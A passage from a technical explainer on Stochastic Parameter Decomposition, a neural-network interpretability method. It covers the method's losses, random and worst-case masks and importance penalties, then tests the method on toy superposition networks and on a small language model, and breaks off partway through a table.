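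L_SPD = L_faithfulness + β₁ L_stochastic + β₂ L_layerwise + β₃ L_importance

β₁ and β₂ were both 1 in the SPD paper's experiments. β₃, the weight of the importance penalty, was much smaller, from 0.003 down to 0.000005.

### How gradients pass through a random draw

Gradient descent requires knowing how the loss would change if each adjustable number changed slightly. A mask drawn at random from a range has no obvious derivative with respect to the ends of that range. SPD therefore draws r from a fixed range, 0 to 1, and calculates the mask as m = g + (1 − g)r. For a given r, this is an ordinary function of g, with derivative 1 − r. Machine-learning researchers call this method the reparametrisation trick.

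Suppose a part contributes 1 to the output, and the predictor wrongly gives it an importance g of 0.5. With r = 0.4, the mask is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.3² = 0.09. The error falls at a rate of 0.6 as the mask rises, and the mask rises at a rate of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 as g rises, so raising g lowers the error at a rate of 0.36. Raising g also increases the penalty, but with p = 1 and a weight of 0.003, the rate is only 0.003. The optimiser therefore adjusts the predictor to give this part a higher importance on similar inputs.

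The same error also trains the part. Let δ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of the matrix. The gradients for the part's two vectors are then

∂L/∂u = m (v·a) δ and ∂L/∂v = m (δ·u) a.

The gradient a part gets is proportional to its mask. If the part's importance is 0, the mask equals the random number r, which averages one half. The part therefore gets about half the gradient it would get if it were fully on, so it can keep improving on inputs where its predicted importance is 0. This matters early in training, when the parts are still nearly random and many of the predicted importances are wrong. In APD, by contrast, a component that was not in the top k for an input got no training signal from the output on that input.

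Importance masks, which set m equal to g with no randomness, would have a similar problem, because the mask and both gradients would be 0 at g = 0. These masks would also test only one removal per input, and a lookup table can pass that test.

Christensen and Smith nevertheless add a loss that uses importance masks alongside the random ones. They argue that random masks give a noisier signal and that a run without randomness helps training converge. Bushnaq and colleagues advise against this in the VPD paper. They found that training on importance masks makes the error under those masks almost vanish, whether or not the decomposition captures more of the target model's computation. Both can be right, because extra training on importance masks may speed up convergence while the random masks still guard against the easiest ways to reduce the error without capturing that computation. But the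 error under importance masks is then no longer a useful separate check on the result.

Clipping the importances between 0 and 1 creates another obstacle to training. If the predictor's raw output is −0.5, a small change to it leaves g at 0, so the gradient that should correct the predictor is zero. The same happens above 1. SPD therefore uses leaky versions of the clipping function, which have a slope of 0.01 where the ordinary function is flat.

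The method uses a different leaky function for each kind of loss. The function for the masks leaks below 0, because only the reconstruction losses can raise an importance that has fallen too low. A raw output of −0.5 therefore gives an importance of −0.005 in the masks. The function for the penalty leaks above 1, so that a raw output of 2 counts as 1.01, because only the penalty can lower an importance that has risen too high. The slightly negative importance in the masks seemed harmless for a part with no effect, but Bushnaq and colleagues later identified it as a fault. VPD keeps the corrective gradient without letting the mask go below zero.

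### Why one draw per step is enough

A single draw tests one of infinitely many combinations of masks, and the resulting update can move a part in the wrong direction. In the example with parts of 3, 0.5 and −0.5, the masks of 0.9 and 0.3 give an output of 3.3, which is too high, so the optimiser lowers all three parts. This correctly moves the 0.5 part towards zero, but it also moves the −0.5 part further from zero.

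Over many draws, the mistakes cancel out, and the average gradient of the squared error is +1/12 for the 0.5 part and −1/12 for the −0.5 part. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so both parts shrink towards zero. The part of 3 has an average gradient of zero, so it stays where it is. Random masks therefore remove the useless pair. The predictor could also eliminate the error by raising both small parts' importances to 1, but that would increase the penalty, whereas parts of size zero add nothing to it.

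Each training step uses many draws even when S = 1, because every input in the batch gets its own. Suppose a part is needed only when a certain feature is on, and the predictor wrongly gives it an importance of 0. If the part contributes 1 to the output, the squared error on inputs where the feature is on has a mean of 1/3 and a standard deviation of about 0.30 across draws. In the SPD paper's superposition networks, each feature is on in 5% of inputs, so a batch of 4,096 has about 205 relevant inputs. The standard deviation of their average error is only about 0.02. Over 40,000 training steps, each part gets 164 million draws.

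Bushnaq and colleagues used S = 1 throughout the SPD paper, and in the VPD paper they report that using more draws makes little difference to training. This fits with how gradient descent usually works, which is by averaging noisy estimates over many small steps. More draws would give a more precise estimate of the average error at each step, but SPD would still be minimising an average. Minimising something else requires choosing the masks differently, such as by using the worst-case masks in VPD.

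### Why splitting a needed part does not lower the penalty

Splitting one component into several smaller ones can often lower a sparsity penalty. In a sparse autoencoder, the penalty usually depends on how strongly each feature is active. If that strength is raised to an exponent of 2, one feature with a strength of 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two copies with a strength of 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. Researchers who penalise activations therefore keep the exponent at 1 or below.

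SPD penalises a part's importance, which depends on whether the part can be removed, not on how large it is. If training split a needed part into two halves, neither could be removed without changing the output. Each half would have an importance of about 1, so the penalty would roughly double for any value of p. This is why Bushnaq and colleagues could use p = 2 in most of their experiments and still get sparse importances.

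Splitting a part into many pieces doesn't lower the loss either. Suppose training divided a part that contributes 1 into 100 equal pieces, and the predictor marked all of them as unimportant. Removing any one piece would change the output by only 0.01. But random masks weaken all the pieces at once, by half on average, so the output would drop to about 0.5 and the squared error would be about 0.25. With p = 1 and a penalty weight of 0.003, keeping the part whole would add only 0.003 to the loss.

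The penalty also doesn't favor separating two unrelated mechanisms that have merged into one part. Two rank-one matrices can merge into one if they share an input or output direction. Suppose one mechanism is needed on 2% of inputs, the other on 3%, and never both together. The merged part has an importance of 1 on 5% of inputs. Separating the mechanisms would give one part with an importance of 1 on 2% of inputs and another on 3%, which adds up to the same penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such merged parts in some later decompositions. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than how often a part is important, so that two rarely used parts add up to a smaller penalty than one that is used more often.

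### Balancing error against penalty

How low an importance can go depends on how much the part matters. The simplest case is a single part that contributes an amount a to the output, while everything else stays intact. A mask of m reduces the contribution to ma, so the squared error is a²(1 − m)². Since 1 − m = (1 − g)(1 − r), this is a²(1 − g)²(1 − r)². The average of (1 − r)² over uniform draws is 1/3. With p = 1 and a penalty weight of w, the expected loss is

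a²(1 − g)²/3 + wg.

Lowering g saves penalty at a constant rate of w, and increases the error at a rate of 2a²(1 − g)/3. The error rises slowly at first, when the part is nearly whole, and then faster. The loss is lowest where the two rates are equal:

g = 1 − 3w/(2a²),

or at g = 0 if this expression is negative. The expression reaches zero when a = √(3w/2), which is about 0.067 for w = 0.003. These are the best importances for a range of effects, with that penalty weight:

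| Effect of the part, a | Best importance, g | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9955 | 0.000007 |
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.00003 |
| 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.0007 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.0008 |

The importance stays close to 1 for large effects, falls quickly as the effect shrinks from 0.2 to 0.07, and is 0 for anything smaller. If a part's effect grows with its inner activation, the best predictor of importance therefore stays at 0 up to some activation and then rises steeply towards 1. This would explain why Sharkey found that little more than a threshold was needed.

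In SPD itself the threshold would be somewhat lower, because the layerwise loss adds a second penalty for the same error. If the network has only one decomposed matrix, the two reconstruction losses are identical and the threshold falls from 0.067 to 0.047. The calculation also assumes that parts don't interact, which is often false in a network with many parts.

A different exponent changes the shape of the curve. With p = 2, the penalty is wg² and the best importance is a²/(a² + 3w). This never reaches zero, however small the effect, because lowering an importance that is already small barely reduces the penalty. With the weight of 0.0001 that Bushnaq and colleagues used for the superposition network with 40 features, a part with an effect of 0.01 would have an importance of 0.25. Lower exponents separate needed and unneeded parts more sharply, but they make training harder. VPD starts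 at p = 2 and gradually lowers it to 0.4.

### Why the parts keep their full size

Even a part with an effect of 1 ends up with an importance slightly below 1. The part itself can still keep its full size, unlike with the shrinkage in APD, because in SPD the importance is only the lower limit of the mask. With an importance of g = 0.9955, the mask varies between 0.9955 and 1, and it is always allowed to be exactly 1.

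The penalty also gives training no direct reason to make the part smaller. It depends on g, and a part half as large would receive the same penalty if it had the same importance. The predictor takes v·a as its input, so a shorter v could change g, but the predictor can cancel this change by rescaling its own weights.

The reconstruction losses are lowest when a part is very slightly too large, about 1.002 instead of 1 in this example, because the extra size makes up for masks that are sometimes below 1. The faithfulness loss pulls the size back towards 1. Both losses are therefore lowest at nearly the same size, unlike APD's simplicity and faithfulness losses.

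### Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight controls how many parts count as important, as k did in APD. But k fixes the average number of parts per input in advance, while the penalty weight sets how large an effect a part must have to count. An input that uses ten mechanisms can have ten important parts and a simpler input can have one, without inputs competing for places in a batch.

Bushnaq and colleagues say the penalty weight w needs much less careful tuning than k. The simple balance above suggests this is partly because the threshold depends on the square root of w, so dividing w by 100 lowers the threshold only from 0.067 to 0.0067. If every needed part's effect is well above this range and every idle part's is well below it, the choice of w barely changes which parts count as important. If idle parts had no effect at all and training had no noise, any penalty weight just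 above zero would be enough.

In real networks, idle parts in superposition still add small amounts of interference to the output. If the penalty weight is too low, SPD keeps parts that only contribute interference. If it is too high, the importances of needed parts drop well below 1 and the reconstruction error rises. Goodfire acknowledges that SPD is still noticeably sensitive to its settings, and the VPD paper lists the penalty weight among the hardest to get right on a language model. This is consistent with the comparison with k, which only concerned small networks where APD had needed very precise tuning.

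For networks whose mechanisms nobody knows, the SPD paper suggests several ways to choose the weight:

- The masked model should perform almost as well as the target model. For a language model, a researcher can judge the loss in performance by asking how much smaller an ordinary model would have to be to do equally badly.
- The reconstruction error should be no larger than the interference one would expect from idle mechanisms in superposition.
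- At least some parts should have an importance of 1 on most inputs. If none do, the weight is probably too high.
- The decomposition should recover any mechanisms that are already known. In a language model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, each token in the vocabulary should have its own part.

If a model has no known mechanisms, researchers can add one to test SPD. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix, which passes its input through unchanged, between two layers of a language model. SPD should identify the matrix as a single mechanism, with as many dimensions as the matrix has rows, whose parts are all important together. If SPD decomposes it differently, researchers need to change the penalty weight or another setting before relying on the rest of the decomposition.

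## Do random masks find the right parts when the answer is known?

On small networks, SPD mostly finds the parts its creators expected, and does so more accurately than APD. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on networks that Braun and colleagues had used to test APD, and on several harder variants. One result changed the researchers' view of which parts of a network were the right ones, so not every "known answer" was settled before the test.

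### Features in superposition

The first two target models are the superposition networks from the APD experiments, which compute ReLU(WᵀWx + b). One compresses five features into two dimensions, and the other compresses 40 into ten. The expected part for each feature is a matrix that keeps that feature's column of W and has zeros everywhere else. This matrix has rank one, so a single subcomponent can represent it.

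SPD started with 20 subcomponents for the smaller model. By the end of training, five of them had each learned one column and the other 15 had shrunk to almost nothing.

Two measures compare the parts with the columns of W. The mean max cosine similarity takes each column, finds the part whose matching column points most nearly the same way, and averages the cosines of the angles between them:

MMCS = (1/n) Σ_j max_c cos(u_c v_c,j , W_j)

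Here n is the number of features, W_j is column j of W, and u_c v_c,j is column j of part c. The mean L2 ratio then compares lengths, using the best-matching part c(j) for each column:

ML2R = (1/n) Σ_j ‖u_c(j) v_c(j),j‖ / ‖W_j‖

Both equal 1 for a perfect match, and a length ratio of 0.9 means that the parts are 10% too short on average.

| Target model | Cosine similarity, SPD | Cosine similarity, APD | Length ratio, SPD | Length ratio, APD |
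|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 | 0.996 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | 1.000 | APD failed | 0.992 | APD failed |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | 1.000 | APD failed | 1.031 | APD failed |

APD already had the directions nearly right, with cosines of 0.998 and 0.996, or angles of about 4 and 5 degrees. SPD reduced these angles to less than 2 degrees. It improved the lengths more. In the two models that both methods decomposed, SPD's parts are within about 1% of the correct length, while APD's are 11% and 6% too short. One would expect this, because SPD penalises a part's importance instead of its size.

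A high cosine similarity means little in two dimensions, where 20 random directions would score about 0.98. The larger model is a better test. One run listed in Goodfire's *SPD paper report* gave this model 200 subcomponents, and 200 random directions in ten dimensions would score only about 0.76.

Neither measure detects whether a part also contains something it shouldn't. The whole matrix W, undivided, would score a perfect 1 on both, because each of its columns matches itself. SPD's parts can't do this, because all the columns of a rank-one matrix lie along the same line. APD's components can have any rank, so interpreting their scores requires looking at the individual components too. For the five-feature model, Braun and colleagues plotted the components and found one feature in each.

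SPD's training on the five-feature model also used four times as many inputs as APD's, and each team trained its own copy of the target model. For this model, Braun and colleagues had to calculate APD's attributions from the components' weights instead of the target model's, a change that didn't help elsewhere. SPD needed no such adjustment, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that its results on both models were consistent across random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices.

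### A matrix that should stay in one piece

Methods that decompose activations often divide features more narrowly as the researcher allows more of them, a problem called feature splitting. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate a layer using only a few active features at a time. Even if the layer applies the same linear map to every input, a transcoder can keep adding features that each cover a narrower set of inputs. Parameter decomposition should be less prone to this because its parts have to add up to the original weights.

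To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues inserted an identity matrix, I, into the middle of both superposition models, which gives ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). The matrix performs a single operation shared by all the features. It has rank two in the smaller model and rank ten in the larger one, so SPD needs at least that many rank-one subcomponents to represent it. Adding one subcomponent for each column of W gives expected totals of 5 + 2 = 7 and 40 + 10 = 50.

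In the five-feature model, SPD can't split the identity matrix into one rank-one part per feature so that only one part is important at a time. Let w_j be feature j's direction in the two-dimensional space. A part that handles feature j alone has to leave w_j unchanged, and the diagonal entries of any rank-one matrix that does this add up to 1. The diagonal entries of the sum of five such parts would therefore add up to 5, but those of the two-dimensional identity matrix add up to 2.

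The five parts can add up to the identity matrix if each supplies only 40% of its feature's signal, as with 0.4 w_j w_jᵀ. The other four parts then have to supply the rest, so all five are important whenever a single feature is on. Leaving the identity matrix as two pieces incurs a smaller penalty, because at most two are ever important.

SPD found the expected number of subcomponents in both models. In the smaller one, two subcomponents added up to the identity matrix, and the others for that matrix had almost no weight. Many pairs of rank-one matrices add up to the identity, so no single pair is the correct one. It matters only that there are two subcomponents and that they act together.

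APD failed to find the right parts in these models, which Bushnaq and colleagues describe as unmanageably difficult for it. They don't give scores for its attempts, so this comparison is weaker than the one on length, where both methods have published numbers. The failure is still plausible, because top-k selection works against components that nearly every input needs.

### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

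The next target model is the network with 50 neurons that approximates x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 features. It first represents the features as a vector in a 1,000-dimensional space, using a fixed random direction for each feature. An input matrix, W_in, maps this vector to the 50 neurons, and an output matrix, W_out, maps their activations back to the same space. The network adds the result to the original vector and computes 100 outputs from the sum.

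Bushnaq and colleagues expected W_in to have 100 parts, one per feature, each connected to many neurons. To check this, they used the neuron contribution, which is how strongly a neuron reads a feature multiplied by how strongly it writes to that feature's output. For example, a neuron that reads feature 7 with strength 0.5 and writes to output 7 with strength 0.4 has a contribution of 0.2. They calculated the contributions for the target model, and again with a single part of W_in in place of the whole matrix.

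The two sets of numbers matched closely for all 100 features. When one feature was active with a value of 0.75, SPD gave high importance to only one part of W_in. APD had also found one component per feature, though less cleanly.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this success. SPD had exactly 100 subcomponents available for each matrix, so it could not have found more than 100 parts in W_in. (The two-layer version had 400 and still ended up with 100, which is better evidence.)

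The test is also easier than "more functions than neurons" suggests. In 1,000 dimensions, 100 random directions are linearly independent, so each part of W_in can read one feature and ignore the other 99 completely. This would be true even if W_in contained random numbers. The experiment shows that training can find the feature-by-feature split starting from random parts, which is not trivial. It is weaker evidence about whether SPD can recognise separate computations that share the same neurons.

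### One output part or a hundred

The two methods split W_out differently. APD split it into about 100 pieces, roughly one per feature, and Braun and colleagues accepted this as correct. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents, many of which were important even when only one feature was on. Bushnaq and colleagues interpret these 50 as a single rank-50 component that carries all the neurons' activations back to the output together, much like the identity matrix in the previous test.

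They say that they were originally unsure which answer was right. Several things persuaded them that APD had been wrong:

- SPD seemed to reproduce the target model's computations more cleanly.
- Its parts didn't take on secondary features, as some of APD's had.
- Its neuron contributions were closer to the target model's and showed less shrinkage.
- The result seemed to fit a theory of computation in superposition that was still unpublished at the time.
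- A poorly chosen k could explain APD's different answer.

The neuron contributions are only indirect evidence here, because the calculation for SPD uses the sum of all the parts of W_out. It would give the same numbers no matter how SPD divided that matrix.

The calculation for the identity matrix gives a more direct reason. W_out receives 50 numbers, one from each neuron, so the 100 features have to share 50 dimensions. If W_out consisted of 100 rank-one parts, one per feature, each part could supply only half of its feature's output on average. Other parts would have to supply the rest, so they would be important too. In the superposition models, a ReLU after the last multiplication removes small errors from idle parts, but nothing comes after W_out, so those errors reach the output.

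This supports SPD's answer if a part counts as removable only when every combination of removals is harmless. A set of APD components could still work when all the others are absent, since those components can have a higher rank and APD removes the others all at once. The correct number of parts depends partly on the definition of removability. The same researchers first accepted 100 parts and then one, so agreement with the "known answer" is weaker evidence for this matrix than for the columns of W in the superposition models.

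### Functions spread over several layers

The last two models do the same task with their neurons divided among layers. One has 100 features and two layers of 25 neurons each, and the other has 102 features and three layers of 17 neurons each. Each function depends on neurons in every layer, so the expected components span layers.

SPD found one part per feature in each layer's input matrix, and the parts for a given feature matched the neurons the target model used for it. The output matrices again looked like one large component, of rank 50 in the two-layer model and rank 51 in the three-layer model. APD had made more mistakes with two layers than with one, and Bushnaq and colleagues report that it worked poorly with more than two layers because it was so sensitive to its settings.

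SPD works on one matrix at a time, so someone still has to decide which parts in different layers belong together. In these experiments, the researchers used the known features to decide. Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* tested whether an algorithm could do it instead. The experiment, published by Goodfire, used 15 finished SPD decompositions, five each for the one-, two- and three-layer models, and grouped parts that tended to be important on the same inputs.

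The score was the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect grouping and 0 for one no better than chance. The groupings scored 1.000 for one and two layers and 0.999 for three. Grouping parts by the similarity of their effects on the output scored slightly below zero, though Mayner had expected better results from that approach. However, the algorithm was given the number of groups to form, which a researcher working on an unfamiliar network would not know.

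The decompositions of the deeper models have some unexplained flaws. Results depend on the random seed, possibly because some starting values are unfavourable. Bushnaq and colleagues give no failure rate. Mayner's scores suggest that good runs are not rare, although published decompositions may not be typical of a team's runs.

In the two-layer model, the parts' neuron contributions are also consistently slightly too large. The one-layer and three-layer models don't show this skew. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know the cause but suspect poorly chosen settings. The skew is a real error even though the right neurons are involved, because if a part is too large, the other parts have to cancel the excess or the sum will no longer match the target model's weights.

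The three-layer model also has many importances slightly above zero. Goodfire notes that the parts with these values have little influence on the masked model, and later versions of its code use a higher threshold, such as 0.1, when counting active parts. Such small values are expected with the penalty exponent of 2 used in these runs, but they make the number of important parts depend on the chosen threshold.

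SPD also needed different settings for the deeper models. The one-layer run used 30,000 training steps and importance predictors with 16 hidden neurons. The three-layer run used predictors with 128 hidden neurons, half the penalty weight and 200,000 steps, although training had largely converged after about 70,000.

### High penalties and negative masks

Bushnaq and colleagues varied the importance penalty on the one-layer network. When the penalty was too low, a single feature made many parts of W_in important, so the decomposition was less sparse than it could have been. At a suitable value, each feature had one important part in W_in, and W_out had 50 parts.

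When the penalty was too high, the importances of needed parts fell far below 1, which raised the reconstruction error. W_out also split into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature, and many of these parts had small importances for other features as well. APD had given a similar answer. A researcher who didn't already favour one large component might have taken this split for real structure in the network.

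The split came largely from a fault in how SPD calculated its masks. Its leaky clipping function let importances fall below zero without limit. With the function's slope of 0.01, a raw output of −20 from the predictor would give an importance of −0.2, and the part's mask could be anything from −0.2 to 1.

A negative mask reverses a part's effect instead of removing it, so a part that normally adds to the output subtracts from it. Negative importances also lower the average mask. With an importance of 0, random masks average 0.5, but with an importance of −0.2 they average 0.4, and with −1 they would average 0. The predictor could therefore push a part's average contribution towards zero, although the random draw is supposed to prevent it from switching parts off. This may have made the split possible, because feature-by-feature parts of W_out would interfere less on average.

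Bushnaq and colleagues report in the VPD paper that negative masks made training unstable. In their correction, any negative raw output gives an importance of exactly 0 when the masked model runs. The gradient calculation still uses a slope of 0.01 for negative raw outputs, but only if the resulting change would raise the importance. This lets a part that SPD has wrongly marked as unimportant recover, without letting raw outputs drift downwards forever.

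With this change, the splitting at high penalties largely disappeared. SPD's result for W_out was therefore less sensitive to the penalty than the original experiment suggested, and random masks do not necessarily cause the splitting. A high penalty can still push importances below 1.

### How strong is the evidence?

The superposition experiments are the most convincing because researchers can work out the right parts from the formula, and the parts SPD finds match them in both direction and length. But the models are very small. The smallest has ten weights in W, and even the three-layer network has only about 100,000 weights for SPD to decompose, all used for the same simple function.

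It is also unclear how much of SPD's improvement over APD comes from random masks. SPD also uses rank-one parts and learns its importances, and the toy experiments don't test the three changes separately. Some of SPD's advantage on the two-layer network could come from rank-one parts alone, since restricting APD to rank-one parts had fixed most of its errors there. Rank-one parts don't explain the difference in length so easily, because APD's simplicity loss penalises the size of a kept component whatever its rank.

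The 50-neuron network may compute fewer functions than its designers thought. Its 100 random directions are not quite at right angles (the typical overlap between two of them is about 0.03), so each feature leaks slightly into the other outputs. The network performs better than one would expect if it represented only 50 functions, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat et al., 2025) found that this advantage grows with the amount of leakage and vanishes without it. The layer therefore seems to gain its advantage by handling mixed inputs, not by computing extra functions. SPD may still have correctly described how the weights read each feature, but it is then doubtful that each part computes its own function.

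The three people who wrote the SPD paper had also worked on APD. That experience should have helped them run the older method properly, but they also chose the test models, the expected answers and the settings. No independent group seems to have published a rerun of these experiments. The closest work is by Christensen and Smith, who used a modified version of SPD to find induction heads (attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence) in a small transformer trained for that purpose. Their work is useful evidence that the approach works on another architecture, but it doesn't check the original results.

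A better version of the 50-neuron test is now available. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) describes a network that does seem to compute more functions than it has neurons. It was trained with a loss based on the fourth power of its errors. The researchers reverse-engineered the network and found that it resembles a theoretical design in which each function uses its own sparse, random set of neurons. They plan to test APD and SPD against this solution. Neither method helped define the solution, so the test would avoid the problem that arose with W_out.

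## How can a network still rely on parts that random masking marks as unimportant?

The tests on small networks compared SPD's parts with the expected ones but did not measure how much damage the worst permitted masks could do. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues point out that no application of SPD had measured this. This matters because a part with an importance of 0 is supposed to be unneeded under every permitted mask, while SPD's training only keeps the average error low. In a network with many parts, the average error can be tiny even though removing all the parts marked unimportant would destroy the output.

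### What a low average leaves open

The SPD paper justifies random masks on the grounds that every combination of removals has some chance of being tested. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that, as the number of draws grows, minimising the random-mask loss approximately enforces the requirement that every permitted mask work. This holds only if the error can reach exactly zero, which almost never happens in practice.

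A low average error limits how common bad masks are. If the error averages 0.01, at most 1% of random draws can have an error of 1 or more. But the average doesn't show which masks are bad, and random draws almost never come near the masks that matter most in practice. Removing 100 unimportant parts completely means setting 100 masks to 0. The chance that a random draw puts all 100 masks below 0.1 is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A network could have an error of 1 on all of those combinations, and the average would change only in the hundredth decimal place.

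The gap between the average and the worst case can also widen as the number of parts grows. In the earlier example of two parts that cancel each other, the worst squared error was six times the average. If 100 such pairs feed the same output, their errors mostly offset one another under random masks, and the average squared error is about 17. The worst masks make all the errors point in the same direction, which gives a squared error of 10,000, or 600 times the average.

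### A signal spread over many parts

A network can rely on parts marked as unimportant even when those parts don't cancel each other out. Suppose that on some input, 100 parts each contribute 0.01 to a signal that reaches a later step, and the predictor gives all of them an importance of 0. The later step outputs 1 if the signal is at least 0.3, and 0 otherwise. In the target model, the signal is 1, so the output is 1.

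Random masks weaken the parts by half on average, so the signal averages 0.5. One uniform mask has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the sum of 100 independent contributions has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √100 × 0.29, or about 0.03. A signal below 0.3 would be almost seven standard deviations below average, which happens less than once in a trillion draws. In SPD's superposition experiments, each part got 164 million draws during training, so random masks would almost certainly never expose the problem. But removing all 100 parts reduces the signal to 0 and breaks the output, and removing any 71 of them also breaks it.

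Random masking doesn't reveal this failure because the masks are independent. If all 100 parts shared one random number, the signal would be uniform between 0 and 1, and the output would fail in 30% of draws. But masking with a shared number wouldn't reveal the problem with the cancelling pair, which causes an error only when its two masks differ.

With fewer parts, random masks find the problem more easily:

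| Number of equal parts carrying the signal | Random draws in which the output fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 6.2% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 0.08% |
| 100 | less than one in a trillion |

Removing all the parts breaks the output in every row. This may help explain why SPD did well on small networks. In the superposition models, each feature had a single part in W, and random masks rarely miss a fault in one part.

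The importance penalty makes the problem worse, because training marks a part as important only if that reduces the average error by more than it adds to the penalty. In the ten-part case, with a penalty weight of 0.003 and an exponent of 1, the average squared error is 0.013 if no part is marked as important. Marking one part adds 0.003 to the penalty and lowers the error to 0.0014, for a total of 0.0044. Guaranteeing a signal of 0.3 requires at least three marked parts, but their penalty alone would be 0.009. Marking one part therefore gives a lower total than marking three, although the output is safe only with three. With 20 parts, the average error is just 0.0008 when none are marked, so marking even one would add more to the penalty than it could remove from the error.

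### When training would prevent this

The spread signal is an illustration, and nobody has reported finding one in exactly this form. The sharp threshold is also an extreme case. With 100 parts, halving the signal has no effect on the output, so random masks create no pressure during training to mark any part as important or to rearrange the parts.

In a real network, halving a signal would usually cause at least a small error. Suppose this error is 0.05 and grows with the square of the missing signal over the range that random masks reach. If all 100 parts belong to the same matrix and share an input or output direction, they add up to a single rank-one matrix and can merge into one part. A merged part with an importance of 1 would add only 0.003 to the penalty and eliminate the error of 0.05. Training would then favour merging, provided that other inputs also use the parts together.

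In SPD, parts cannot merge if they are in different matrices, or if they are in the same matrix but differ in both their input and output directions. Marking all 100 parts as important would add 0.3 to the penalty, six times the error it would remove. Marking just one would add 0.003 and reduce the error by at most 0.001. The loss is therefore lowest when all 100 have an importance of 0. This holds however badly the output fails when the signal drops below 0.3, because random masks almost never reduce the signal that far.

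This kind of hidden reliance is more likely in language models. They have many matrices, so a signal can travel through parts that cannot merge, and some of their steps still work when a signal is weakened. For example, the model in the VPD paper rescales activations to a standard size before they enter a layer. If masks halved everything in a layer's input, the rescaling would undo the change, but it could not restore a missing signal.

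### Training without worst-case masks

When Bushnaq and colleagues used only random masks on language models, they found several faults that had not appeared in small networks. To isolate the effect of worst-case masks, they trained a control decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model without them but kept the training configuration otherwise the same. They then compared how well the two masked models predicted text at different values of r, which sets how far each mask lies above its lower limit.

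Training with worst-case masks greatly improved the results at small values of r, where the masks remove the unimportant parts almost completely. One would expect this if the control decomposition contained spread signals. When many independent masks average one half, random training mostly trains the parts to work at about half strength and gives little information about what happens when all the masks approach zero together.

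The VPD paper also reports that without worst-case training, an optimiser can find permitted masks that give a "worse-than-random" reconstruction loss. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a prediction loss of about 10.8, compared with 2.71 for the target model. A masked model with a loss above 10.8 would be making confident wrong predictions.

The result at small r probably matters more in practice. An optimiser that tunes the masks can sometimes do damage by exploiting slight interference between circuits in superposition, which a researcher might reasonably want to ignore. Removing nearly all the unimportant parts involves no such tuning, and a short explanation of the network depends on being able to remove them. The control run kept VPD's other changes, including its larger importance predictor and corrected clipping function, so the older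 versions of these can't explain the failure. But this was one run on one small language model, and other networks may have more or less of the problem.

### The princess and her crown

A single sentence shows what hidden reliance looks like. After "The princess lost", the language model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Hundreds of parts are important on a typical prompt, because the trained importances have to account for every prediction at every position. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to find only the parts behind this one prediction, so they froze the parts and searched for new importances for this prompt. The search started from the trained importances and minimised

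−λ log p(her) + the importance penalty,

where p(her) is the masked model's probability for "her" and λ sets how much this counts against the penalty.

The search was run with three kinds of mask, and the surviving parts were then tested against worst-case masks, which an optimiser chose in four steps. The optimiser controlled the masks only for parts that had originally been important somewhere on the prompt, and the other parts were masked at random. This restriction was meant to stop it from exploiting interference from thousands of idle parts.

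| Masks used in the search | Parts kept | "her" under importance masks | "her" under random masks | "her" under worst-case masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance masks | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random masks | 14 | not reported | not reported | below 0.0005 |
| Random and worst-case masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six parts look like a good explanation. Four of them carry information about the princess's gender forward to the word "lost". The other two respond to the verb and raise the probability of a pronoun such as "her". All six correspond almost exactly to the parts with the largest estimated effects in the two main pathways of the 150-part set, so the search did find parts that the model uses. Removing one of the six from the target model makes "his" the top prediction.

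Random masks don't reveal anything missing from the six-part set, and even raise the probability of "her" from 0.895 to 0.969. But worst-case masks reduce that probability to almost zero while leaving all six parts unmasked. Searching with random masks instead finds a slightly larger set that fails in the same way. The 150-part set does much better, although its worst-case probability of 0.443 is still below the target model's 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that this set also misses some of the relevant computation.

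The six parts generalise a little. When the researchers changed "princess" to "lady" and kept the same six parts at the same positions, importance masks again gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but with random masks it dropped to 0.275. So the apparent robustness to random masks did not carry over to an almost identical sentence.

The results were similar for "The prince lost his crown", where the target model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Searching with importance masks again found six parts, which could produce the right prediction but were not robust to worst-case masks. Adding worst-case masks to the search gave 160 parts and a worst-case probability of 0.383. Of the 150 parts found for the princess sentence, 95 also appear in this set at the same positions, as one would expect if both sets capture much of the same mechanism.

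The difference between six parts and 150 overstates the effect of the masks, because the search that found six used an importance penalty about 11 times heavier. A third prompt, "< u , v", allows a fairer comparison. The model has to predict a closing angle bracket. The search with importance masks kept 14 parts and the one with worst-case masks kept 158, although the first search's penalty was only twice as heavy. The 14-part set also failed completely under worst-case masks. The type of mask still seems to make a large difference, but nobody has published a comparison with equal penalties.

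### Why a pruned network can beat the original

The six parts give "her" a higher probability than the full model does because the search rewards raising that probability. The term −log p(her) keeps falling until the probability reaches 1, whatever the target model predicts. The target model also assigns some probability to other plausible words, such as "the" or "his", so removing the parts that support those words improves the score.

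A simple sum illustrates this. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so positive values favour "her" and negative values favour other words. Suppose the six parts contribute +2, many other parts that support "her" contribute +8, and many opposing parts contribute −9.7:

| Parts that remain | Log-odds | Probability of "her" |
|---|---|---|
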